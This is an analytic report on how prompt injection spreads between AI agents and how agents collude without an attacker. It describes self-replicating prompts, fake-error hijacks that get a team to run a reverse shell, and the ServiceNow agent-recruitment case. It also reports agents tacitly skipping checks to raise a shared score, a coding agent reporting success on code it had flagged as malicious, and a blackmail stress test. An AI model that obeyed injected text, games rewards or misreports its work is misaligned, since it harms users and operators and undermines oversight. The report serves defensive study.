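# Prompt injection and emergent coordination as routes to collusion between AI agents

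## Agents, prompt injection and collusion: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal someone has given it. It may search files, write and run code, send emails or pay bills. Companies have started to run such agents in groups. Agents collude when they cooperate toward an end that conflicts with the purpose or rules of the system they belong to. This can happen in two ways. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text that an agent mistakes for an instruction, and the effects reach other agents through the messages and files they share. In emergent coordination, agents work together against their instructions without an outsider's involvement, because of incentives, shared channels or their derivation from the same model.

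### Agents and the links between them

A language model on its own takes in text, called a prompt, and puts out text in response. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), says that a model becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop. The model plans a step and writes down an action. The program, or "harness", carries out the action and feeds the result back as more text, which the model uses to plan again.

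A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or act on the same environment, so that one agent's actions can depend on another's. A folder that both can write to is enough to connect them. The agents can also be copies of each other. If a company starts ten copies of one agent, they count as ten agents because each has its own task and its own record of events.

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. The reading agent opens each invoice and copies out the supplier, the amount and the account number, with a note on anything odd. The approving agent looks for a matching purchase order. The paying agent sends the money. The company could join them in a chain, where each passes its result to the next. It could instead add an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts to the other three (its subagents) and collects their answers, so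 the three never communicate directly. Or it could give them a shared board, such as a spreadsheet of open invoices, where they work as peers and each picks up whatever is ready. The arrangement determines which agents can influence each other. In a one-way chain, a bad result can affect only the agents downstream, while on a shared board any agent can affect any other.

Reid and colleagues asked people at marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that deliberately connected teams of agents were still rare as of mid-2026, except in coding, where commercial products have an orchestrator that starts worker agents in parallel. Some customer-service systems have a router agent that passes the query to a specialist agent, often with only one agent active at a time. The same study notes that employees' separate assistants may also interact through shared documents, calendars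 and code, creating a multi-agent system that nobody planned.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell an order from a document

All the information an agent can act on is in its context window, the text that the model processes each time it produces output. For the approving agent, this text starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing orders ("approve only invoices that match a purchase order"). The user's request to clear today's pile comes next, followed by messages from the reading agent and tool outputs, such as the order database's replies and the invoice itself. These sources have very different authority. The operator may give the agent instructions, but the agent should treat the invoice only as information.

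Developers label the parts, but the labels are just more text in the stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with an older flaw that let a visitor type a database command into a web form and have the database run it. Engineers fixed that flaw with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database engine can never treat the contents of a form field as a command. A language model allows no such guarantee, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. He therefore thinks the flaw in language models may never go away the way the database flaw largely did.

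Prompt injection is text that exploits this by making a model follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user gave. The oldest form, direct prompt injection, fits this definition only loosely, because the user is the attacker and types in text meant to override the operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool output, and the user may be the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They noted that until then everyone had assumed that the person prompting the model was the person using it.

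A model can confuse data with instructions even when nobody intends harm. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a model acting as an email client. The model was told to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. When a friendly message about a team event asked for a reply to confirm, the model sent one.

The same researchers also found a way to measure the failure. They took a small request, the probe, and placed it once among the instructions and once in the data. One passage that the model had only to classify as positive or negative ended with a request for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" turned up in the output, the model had carried out a request that it should only have classified. Their score is a fraction:

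separation = (probes carried out among the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (probes carried out among the instructions)

A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would score 1. None of the models tested on a dataset of 9,160 items scored high, and careful prompt wording and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful.

Those were 2024 models, and newer ones do much better against plain attacks. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had agents summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to leak a file. Most models obeyed in 0 to 2% of runs, though one obeyed in 26%. Ye and colleagues think the newer models have mostly learned to recognise known attacks rather than to tell who is speaking. They point out that determined human testers still succeed almost every time against models with near-perfect benchmark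 scores.

They trained a simple classifier to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role the model was assigning to each token: operator, user, tool output, its own reasoning or its answer. The training passages were identical except for their role labels, so the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then tested text whose label and style disagreed. In one test conversation, passages labelled "user" but written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as 85% reasoning and 2% user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but in a related attack, rewriting the injected text to keep its argument and remove the imitated style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

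This is a problem for a group of agents because a peer's message is written by a language model, so it is fluent, on topic and in a language model's style. Reid and colleagues list agents' tendency to treat upstream requests as authorised as a risk factor. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a component that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none, and David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies. In the invoice team, the paying agent holds the bank credentials, so someone without them may still be able to trigger a payment through the text of an invoice.

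### One invoice, two routes

Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another, whether the result is helpful or harmful. The approving agent coordinates with the reading agent when it waits for that agent's note, as the company wants. Collusion is coordination by some agents toward an end that conflicts with the purpose or rules of their system. It is tacit when the agents reach that end without any agreement or message. For example, two shops on the same street can keep prices high without communicating if each has seen the other match every price cut and both stop cutting.

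In the first of two hypothetical runs of the invoice team, a fraudster bills the company for goods that nobody ordered. The invoice contains a sentence, in type too pale for a person to notice, that tells any software opening it to record the order check as complete. The sentence enters the reading agent's context window as part of the document, but the model treats it as an instruction and writes in its note that the invoice matches an order. The approving agent is supposed to look for a match, but it relies on the reading agent's note, skips the search and approves the invoice. The paying agent finds the approval and pays. Only the reading agent is compromised, meaning that it follows injected instructions. The other two act on a false report. If the reading agent had also copied the hidden sentence into its note, the injection could have taken over the approving agent as well.

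In the second run, there is no attacker. An honest supplier sends the same invoice twice by mistake. To keep its suppliers happy, the company has given the three agents a joint bonus, a score that all of them can see and that rises with every invoice paid within a day. Whenever the reading agent notes a mismatch, the approving agent investigates, the payment misses the deadline and the score doesn't rise. The reading agent therefore starts writing shorter notes that leave out small mismatches. The approving agent starts to treat an empty note as a match, and the paying agent stops waiting for an order number. By the time the second copy of the invoice arrives, no remaining check would catch it, and the company pays twice. This collusion is unprompted because no instruction told the agents to skip the checks, and tacit because none of their messages contains a plan to do so.

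The payment record may look the same in both cases, yet the remedies differ. Strip the hidden sentence from the first invoice and the team works as intended. The second run contains no sentence to strip, and the company has to change the bonus. (Or it could have the bank software refuse any payment without a valid, unused order number, which would have stopped both.)

### Whether collusion needs intent

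Many people would object to calling either run collusion, because they think collusion requires a shared goal, or at least an intention to work together. Without one, they see only error. On this view, a clerk who believes a forged note is not an accomplice, and three clerks who each get a bit careless under pressure have not conspired. The view has some merit, since it separates error from conspiracy, which courts and managers treat very differently.

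The idea of collusion is hard to apply to software. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) find no universal definition of the term. It usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, but they point out that it may be hard to speak of intent in simple systems such as trading algorithms. They define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and include agents whose interests already coincide, as in the invoice team. Reid and colleagues also use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming that the agents understand or intend it. However, their glossary reserves "algorithmic collusion" for agents that act for different parties, which would exclude the invoice team because it works for one company.

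This report uses "collusion" in the behavioural sense throughout, whether the agents have one owner or several. (A formal definition comes with the experiments on cooperative teams.) An observer can then judge from logs and outcomes whether agents colluded, without a theory of their intent. But the boundary of the behavioural sense is unclear. If two copies of one model misread the same smudged figure, their shared error should not count as collusion. A reasonable test is whether one agent's conduct would change if the other's did. Even this test is difficult to apply to identical models, because they can match each other's choices without communicating.

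### The warnings

Researchers worried about groups of agents well before there was much evidence of a problem. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues expected that injected text could spread like a computer worm, with email assistants reading a malicious message and then forwarding it.

The fullest warning came from Hammond and colleagues, in a survey with more than forty authors that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In the survey's experiment, two models had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle, one trained on American rules (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull over to the left). They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without that training. Conflict is failure among agents with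 different goals, where some could have done better without making the others worse off, as when two departments' agents race to empty a shared budget. Collusion, the third category, is undesirable cooperation between agents.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models improve. They are less hopeful about collusion, which concerns them partly because many safety schemes have one model check another, and this only works if the two do not cooperate. They treat security, which covers attackers, as one of seven risk factors rather than as one of the three failures. Any of these factors can lead to more than one kind of failure.

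A 2025 essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes the two routes more clearly. It warns that attackers will use prompt injection to exploit the traffic between agents, and separately that agents interacting at scale could start to collude with no attacker involved. The evidence for the second warning was thin. One of the essay's main examples, a stress test in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail, involved a single agent. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledged that most of the work on AI collusion was either speculative or came from simple settings.

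In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson judged that the threats had become real by August 2026. His main case is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which he describes as "agents colluding in settings meant to be independent". He concludes that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each member is safe. Anderson works for the foundation that published the 2025 survey and paid for the SIPRI essay, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems. This does not weaken the evidence from the incidents themselves, which neither the foundation nor its authors produced.

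## How an injected instruction spreads from agent to agent

In the invoice team, the fraudster needed only one false note from the reading agent, because the other agents' job was already to pay invoices. An attacker who wants the customer database has to give orders to an agent with access to it. The agent that opens outside documents seldom has that access, and the agent that does may never read anything an outsider wrote. The attacker therefore needs inter-agent injection, a prompt injection that arrives in a message from another agent.

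Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* how one injected text could spread through a whole chain of agents. They used a self-replicating prompt, which also makes each agent pass it on.

### The parts of a self-replicating prompt

Lee and Tiwari's injected text has four parts. The first overrides the agent's task, so that a summarising agent stops summarising and follows the injected text instead. The second, the payload, divides the attacker's work by role or tool, so an agent with a database gets a different job from an agent that writes code. The third, which they call "data", is a note that agents add to as the text spreads. They can add stolen records or a list of their own tools, which helps an attacker who doesn't know the system's design. The fourth is an instruction to reproduce the entire text in the agent's output. That output is the next agent's input, so the text enters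 a new context window and the cycle starts again.

Lee and Tiwari call the result "recursive collapse". A healthy chain of three agents applies three different functions in turn to a request x, for example reading, analysing and writing up:

answer = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

Once the text has taken hold, all three agents apply the same function g, and only the data note changes on the way:

answer = g(g(g(x, data)))

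The agents still do different things, because g contains a different job for each role. But all the jobs now come from the attacker.

### One document, one theft

In the data-theft example, the attacker plants the text in a web page. A user then makes an ordinary request, and the team's web reader opens the page to answer it. The web reader follows the text and outputs a copy of it. The database manager receives that copy from the web reader, retrieves internal records, writes them into the data note and passes everything on. The coder finds the records in the note and writes a short program to send them to the attacker's server, and a code-execution tool runs it.

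None of the three agents could have done this alone. The web reader has no database access, and the database manager needs the coder to get data out. Each agent also acts within its role, since web readers open pages, database managers query databases and coders write code, so you would find nothing wrong by checking any single agent's permissions.

Spreading scams, malicious links or slanted content requires less coordination between agents. Each agent passes the injected instruction to the next, except the last, which gives the user the attacker's message without the instruction.

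### What Lee and Tiwari measured

The researchers tested two OpenAI models that were current in 2024, GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent in each chain read emails, PDFs or web pages, and the agents after it (a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer) refined the answer. The researchers wrote 120 user requests and paired each with three kinds of attack (scam, malware and content manipulation), for a total of 360 cases. For the theft tests, they invented a file of personal records. A theft counted as a success only if the first agent was compromised, a second retrieved the records and a third wrote the code to send them out.

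The chains used either global messaging, where every agent saw the complete message history, or local messaging, where an agent saw only part of the history, from the agents before it. For comparison, Lee and Tiwari used a simpler injection that told the first agent to output an order for the second but included nothing to make the order spread further.

With global messaging, where every agent reads the full history, the self-replicating version of the three simpler attacks succeeded about 14% more often than the plain version on GPT-4o, and roughly three times as often on GPT-3.5. For data theft in longer chains, however, the plain version did better by about 8% on average. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to the added difficulty of copying the text while also retrieving and passing on data. With local messaging, which limits what each agent sees, the self-replicating attack succeeded about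 a fifth less often, because it ended as soon as one agent failed to pass the text on. The plain version hardly got past two agents, which rules out a theft that needs three. Replication is therefore worthwhile when agents see only some of the messages, but it can make an attack less effective when they see them all.

GPT-3.5 was harder to compromise than GPT-4o, mostly because it was worse at following the attacker's instructions. Among failed attacks, GPT-4o had ignored the self-replicating text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the copy, made an error or did nothing. So the stronger model was better at recognising the attack, and at carrying it out once fooled. The tests covered only two old models from one company, and used handwritten attack texts and simple chains.

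Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. The researchers planted the text in one agent by overwriting its system prompt. On average, it took 4.7 turns to compromise all the agents in a town of 10 and 6.3 turns in a town of 20. The figures for the town of 50 work out at about 11 turns, a little over twice as long as for the town of 10. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of carriers can at most double, so even a text that never failed would need six turns to get from 1 agent to 50. Growth slowed toward the end as carriers increasingly met other carriers. The spread also depended on a trick that made the agents' memory system rank the text as important. Without the trick, the spread died out after three turns.

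Eight months earlier, Gu, Zheng and colleagues had run a similar but much larger simulation in *Agent Smith* (2024). They placed one manipulated image in the memory of a single agent and let up to a million agents chat in random pairs, all running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images. The attack spread exponentially, without further action by the attacker, until almost all the agents were compromised. No one runs anything like a million identical copies of one weak model chatting at random, but the simulation shows how quickly an injected instruction spreads once each compromised agent compromises more than one other.

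### The arithmetic of spread

Two small calculations explain most of these results. Both use invented numbers. The first is for a chain of agents, where a hop is the passage of the text from one agent to the next. Even a small chance of failure at each hop makes the text much less likely to survive a long chain. If the next agent both obeys the text and copies it properly with probability 0.8, the text survives five hops with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.95 per hop the result is 0.77, and at 0.5 it is 0.03.

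Among peers, the text can travel by many paths, and its spread depends on the number of contacts times the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose each agent carrying the text contacts four agents that don't yet have it and succeeds with probability 0.3. It produces 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 new carriers on average, so ten carriers lead to twelve, then to about fourteen, and to about sixty in the tenth round. With a success rate of 0.2, the product is 0.8, so ten carriers lead to eight, then to about six, and the outbreak fades. The text spreads if the product is above 1, so at a success rate of p, each carrier must contact more than 1/p new agents. A rate of 0.3 is therefore enough among well-connected peers, although in a chain it would give the text only about one chance in 400 of surviving five hops.

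Several teams have since measured how often an injected instruction succeeds at each hop. The oldest result is for Morris II, a self-replicating prompt for email assistants that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the prompt both copied itself and carried out its payload nearly 100% of the time across 20 hops with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell to 64%. If the 64% is the share of chains still intact at the end, even Gemini passed the text on about 98% of the time at each hop.

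Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running a personal agent with access to the user's files and messaging apps. They ran 2,250 trials across five models. A trial counted as a success only if the target stored the injected text, carried out the payload after a restart and passed the text on. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5.

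The text also travelled for up to five hops by three different routes. The success rate per hop was 0.74 when each agent had to write the text out again, 0.86 when agents only recommended a web address that held it, and 0.96 when they recommended an add-on package that held it. If every hop had the same success rate, about 22% of chains would survive five hops by rewriting, compared with about 82% by package. Rewriting also weakened the text along the way, so an order that began as a "Coordinator directive" might arrive as a "Peer suggestion". The other two routes avoid this because each agent passes on only a pointer to an unchanging text.

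Zhang and colleagues assumed that every agent has five contacts per round. That gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new carriers for the most compliant model and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for the most resistant, both well above 1, and they project that the text would take over most of a population of 40,000 agents. They measured the success rates but guessed the number of contacts. They also acknowledge that the test channels lacked the steady traffic of a real group chat and the people who might notice a strange request. I would read the projection as a demonstration of the formula and as weak evidence about OpenClaw's actual users.

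*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which has the most recent measurements, tracks an injected goal through simulated networks of assistants running on newer models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the goal reached 38% of the assistants, and 24% of chains reached a fourth hop. With Kimi-K2.6, the figures were 47% and 44%. Two other models were much easier to exploit, with estimated success per hop of 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. From the same three starting assistants, the goal reached nearly every assistant running on either of these two models, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it failed to reach some outlying assistants in every network.

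An injected instruction can spread between agents that don't exchange messages. In *CARI* (2026), an instruction to collect the user's IP address passed through five coding agents in a row, with each of three models. Each agent started afresh, with no shared conversation, and was linked to the previous agent only by a file that agent had written. The result shows that an instruction can spread this way but doesn't measure how often it does.

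### Where the epidemic analogy fails

Contacts times success per contact is the formula for a contagious disease, and it misleads in several ways when the carriers are language models.

An average success rate hides differences between agents. A rate of 0.3 could mean that every agent follows an injected instruction three times in ten, or that three agents in ten always follow it and the other seven never do, in which case the spread stops at three. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that susceptibility varied between models. They used a language model to evolve self-spreading texts over many generations, keeping those that spread best, and then tested them on agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even an agent that started with the text in its own standing instructions deleted it and warned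 its partner. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. The text would not spread among copies of an immune model, but a company that runs a hundred copies of a susceptible one has no immune agents to slow the spread.

An injected text can also lose its harmful content as it spreads. Some of the texts carried an ideology, and agents that passed it on in their own words often softened it. After some hops, one text about the rights of AI systems had become a general appeal for agents to treat each other as real, but it was still spreading just as well. The texts that kept their content mostly did so by including an instruction to copy them word for word. Counting the agents that carry a text can therefore overstate the harm.

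The formula fails for a different reason on a shared board. If every agent reads every post, one post reaches them all and the instruction doesn't need to replicate. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an attacker could simply flood Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with posts. Success per contact also seems to fall as contacts increase. In their local copy of Moltbook, agents distrusted what they read, unrelated posts diluted the injected text, and the researchers' breeding method failed to produce a text that spread. On the real site, they found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one.

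The simple formula gives each target one chance to resist, but an agent in a busy channel may meet the same text repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues compared the success rate on the first attempt with the rate within three attempts. It rose from 54% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 48% to 56% for GLM-5. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have reached about 90% and 86%. Repetition therefore makes success more likely, but many refusals hold up under it, and how many depends on the model.

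### What the layout changes

Lee and Tiwari's comparison of global and local messaging suggests that a system's layout largely determines how far an injected text spreads. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested that idea more broadly, running 1,356 cases against six published multi-agent systems. Each case used one malicious agent or one point of entry. The attack could come in through an outside input, an agent's role description or a message altered on its way between agents. Its aim was to hijack the system, make it fail at its task or extract confidential information.

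The table gives their results for hijacking with GPT-4o-mini. MetaGPT has no medical figure because An and colleagues tested it only on code.

| System | How the agents work together | Hijacked on coding tasks | Hijacked on medical questions | Coding tasks solved with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Fixed pipeline of software roles | 100% | n/a | 51% |
| LLM Debate | Agents propose and criticise answers | 100% | 25% | 54% |
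| Self Consistency | Several answers, then pooled | 95% | 15% | 53% |
| AutoGen | User and assistant roles in conversation | 81% | 47% | 51% |
| AgentVerse | Group discussion with a critic | 48% | 23% | 58% |
| CAMEL | Role-play with a one-way critic | 20% | 0% | 14% |

Layout clearly isn't the only factor in whether an attack succeeds. LLM Debate uses the same layout for code and medical questions, yet attackers hijacked it every time on code and a quarter of the time on medical questions. An and colleagues think code is more exposed because a malicious instruction is easy to embed in it, hard to spot and directly executable. In a separate experiment, they changed only the agents' role descriptions, and an attack that had worked almost every time became largely ineffective.

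An and colleagues credit the better results of AgentVerse and CAMEL to the critic, an agent that looks for faults in the others' work. A critic that exchanged many messages with the other agents helped the system resist attacks but often failed to stop malicious content from circulating. A critic with one-way communication contained it better. CAMEL's low numbers are weaker evidence of resistance, though, because it solved only 14% of the coding tasks and 7% of the medical questions even without an attack. An and colleagues suspect that it often failed to carry out injected instructions for the same reason it failed at ordinary tasks, so its apparent safety, like GPT-3.5's, may reflect a lack of ability.

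Using a more capable model didn't help. Of the three models tested, GPT-4o-mini was the most robust, ahead of the larger GPT-4o. But these models are from 2024, and An and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 or Gemini 3 because of the cost of the experiments.

An orchestrator concentrates the risk in one place. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a six-agent team that analysed financial documents under an orchestrator. Planting instructions in tool outputs worked in 43% of attempts, planting them in messages between agents in 31%, and manipulating the orchestrator's coordination in 28%. Manipulating coordination succeeded least often but did the most damage, because the orchestrator decides which agent does what. The study is small, with 50 attempts for each type of attack, and its models are from 2024. The reported rates are the highest among three models, so a typical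 system would probably be somewhat less vulnerable.

The clearest test of layout on newer models comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who had six agents work on a shared coding project. One agent carried a self-spreading belief and could at first only send messages. It could message all of the other five in one layout, but in the second it could message only one, which could then message the rest. Beliefs that spread well in the first layout mostly failed in the second, usually because the agent in the middle didn't pass them on. The researchers had optimized the beliefs' wording for the first layout, so an attacker who prepared for the second might do better. Content also mattered. A belief in AI supremacy over humans took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

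Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the threat real but limited for now. Effective injections are hard to produce and often fail on other models, and a short warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all spread in their tests. Today's coding agents also tend to share one machine, so an attacker who compromises one agent has access to everything and gains little from reaching the rest. The researchers expect this to change as companies give specialised agents separate permissions. An attacker may then have to go through several agents to reach the one with the right permission.

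## How injected text makes several agents work toward the attacker's goal

A self-replicating prompt has to take over every agent on its path, but an attacker can often get the whole team to work for them by injecting text that misleads the orchestrator about what the task requires. This can work even if most of the agents never see the text. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, named this control-flow hijacking. In a multi-agent system, control flow means which agent acts next and what request it receives.

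### A false error message

An agent's report to the orchestrator usually contains what Triedman and colleagues call data, such as the text of a file, and metadata, such as status reports and error messages. The orchestrator uses the metadata to decide what to do next. If a file won't open, a good orchestrator tries another way, and the attack exploits this persistence.

In the main test, a user asks the team for the contents of a web page that belongs to an attacker. The orchestrator sends the browsing agent, which finds a fake error message and an instruction to download a file instead. The browsing agent reports this, and the orchestrator has the file downloaded and opened. The file begins with another fake error message, which says the file has to run as a program before anyone can view it, and the file-reading agent reports this too. The orchestrator still has no answer for the user,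 so it asks the code-running agent to run the file. The program opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the user's machine.

Triedman and colleagues define the attack in terms of the list of actions that the agents take, where each output helps determine the next action. A document d′ hijacks the system if the actions after an agent reads it are the ones the attacker specified:

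a₁ → a₂ → … → read(d′) → attacker's actions

The attacker controls d′ and nothing else, and has to wait for a user to send the team to it.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) close to their default settings, with four models from OpenAI and Google that were current in 2024. In AutoGen's Magentic-One and Selector layouts, an orchestrator picks the next agent, and Magentic-One also keeps a written record of progress. In AutoGen's Round Robin layout, the agents take turns in a fixed order. The researchers ran each combination of layout and model 60 times, with ten runs for each pairing of three wordings of the error and two of the user's request. The table shows how often the web attack got the malicious program to run. The last column shows how often it ran when a user simply asked for it, averaged over models (for CrewAI, GPT-4o only).

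| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | User asks outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | n/a | n/a | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 50% |

Triedman and colleagues report an overall success rate of 45 to 64%, depending on the system, which is probably too low. The AutoGen rows in the table average 67 to 77%, but the paper gives lower averages for them. Those lower figures match the results for a different attack, which used a file already on the user's machine, so the researchers seem to have swapped the two sets of averages.

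Round Robin has no orchestrator that an attacker could mislead about which agent should act next, yet it was no safer than the other AutoGen layouts. The code-running agent gets a turn anyway, so the attacker only has to influence what it does.

Routing the attack through a download also made it work more often. When the researchers put the false error and the program on a single page, the attack worked only about a fifth of the time on AutoGen. A screenshot of the page that led to the download, with no machine-readable text, worked about a third of the time.

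### Why the agents' caution didn't protect the team

GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when a user asked it to directly, and it explicitly refused in 72% of those runs. As part of a hijacked team, the same model ran the program in 58 to 90% of runs. The rates differ because none of the agents has to agree to anything that looks like an attack. The file reader accurately reports an error, as its job requires. The orchestrator learns from this trusted agent that the file has to be run, and the code-running agent then receives an ordinary instruction from the orchestrator. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a dangerous sequence of calls can arise without any recipient following the malicious request.

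Even when one agent noticed the danger, its warning often had no effect on the others. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file-reading agent wrote one instead and added a comment that nobody should run it, but the code-running agent ran it. Once, a team asked to describe a harmless file finished the task, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

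These examples are single runs, and the results in the table vary more than the examples suggest. Both Gemini models would often run the program when a user asked (41% of runs for Flash and 37% for Pro), so they had little caution for the attack to overcome. On MetaGPT, asking directly worked slightly more often than the attack did.

Triedman and colleagues also argue that hijacking is a different kind of attack from indirect prompt injection, because three known injection templates almost never worked on the same systems (0 to 1%). The distinction is partly a matter of definition. This report counts a false error message with an instruction to run a file as indirect prompt injection, because the instruction is still planted in a document. The comparison does show that models trained to spot older wordings, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, may miss an instruction written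 as a system message. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that newer models have mostly learned to recognise known attacks.

A more capable orchestrator could make attacks more likely to succeed. On CrewAI, the researchers also tried a longer attack that required the team to compile a profile of the user from private data, download a script and send the profile out. When the attack came from a local file, it succeeded in 37 to 65% of runs with GPT-4o as orchestrator and 23 to 42% with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers think that better orchestrators complete long attacks more reliably for the same reason that they complete other long tasks more reliably. But these are old models, and a newer one may also be better at noticing that a text file shouldn't need to be executed.

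### Borrowed permissions

The file reader in these tests couldn't run programs, so it got another agent to run them. This is the confused-deputy fault described earlier, with the second agent as the deputy. An agent that reads untrusted text and has few permissions can gain the use of every permission held by the agents that act on its messages. An attacker can exploit a missing restriction in the same way. Paul and Nandy list an attack in which injected text makes the orchestrator send the coding agent work that needs a compliance check, though the coding agent has no compliance rules.

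The attack depends on agents accepting each other's messages too readily. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), subagents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently, and an attacker can use a compromised subagent's trusted position to send instructions to the orchestrator or to other subagents.

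In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are more likely to follow a malicious instruction from another agent than one from a document. They gave agents built on 18 models available in July 2025 access to a command line and tried to make them install malware. Seventeen models complied when the instruction was in the user's prompt, 15 when it was in a document the agent had retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on.

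The result, often cited as a measure of misplaced trust, rests on only three models that withstood the poisoned document and then obeyed a peer. The other 15 obeyed both, so we can infer little about whom they trust more. The figures also count how many models gave in, not how often each one did. They support the claim that a peer's request can get past a refusal, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

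Agents evidently don't believe everything a peer writes, however. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in which one malicious agent used only persuasive language on the others, and it failed in every domain, with every model and in every layout. An argument for doing something harmful may be easier to recognise than a false report that a file won't open, because agents routinely exchange reports like that.

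### ServiceNow: an agent that recruits a colleague

Large companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests, such as IT support tickets. ServiceNow's Now Assist AI agents can find one another and share work. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how someone with almost no access could exploit this.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and categorized support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description field told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do so itself.

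When the administrator asked for the ticket to be categorised, the sorting agent followed the injected instructions and the system brought in the record-keeping agent, which copied the confidential text into the ordinary user's own ticket, where the user could read it. This worked because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, in this case the administrator, regardless of who wrote the text they read. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records out of the system.

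ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Three default settings made recruitment possible: the default model supported agent discovery, the system grouped agents on the same channel into one team, and it marked newly published agents as discoverable. The attack worked only where the agents' tools could act without a person's approval.

Costello reported the behaviour to ServiceNow, which confirmed that it was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. That description is fair, and it makes the case more worrying than a bug would, because any operator who kept the default settings would have the same links between agents.

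AppOmni had a commercial interest in this finding, because on 19 November it launched a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for this kind of attack (AppOmni, 2025). ServiceNow's confirmation that the agents behaved as designed makes the mechanism credible. But Costello's account describes a demonstration and gives no success rate, so how often an attack would succeed is unknown. It also gives no evidence that a criminal has used the method.

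### Coding agents that change each other's settings

Programmers often run two coding agents on one project, for instance so that one can review the other's work. The agents may never exchange a message, but each stores its settings and standing instructions in files that the other can often write to.

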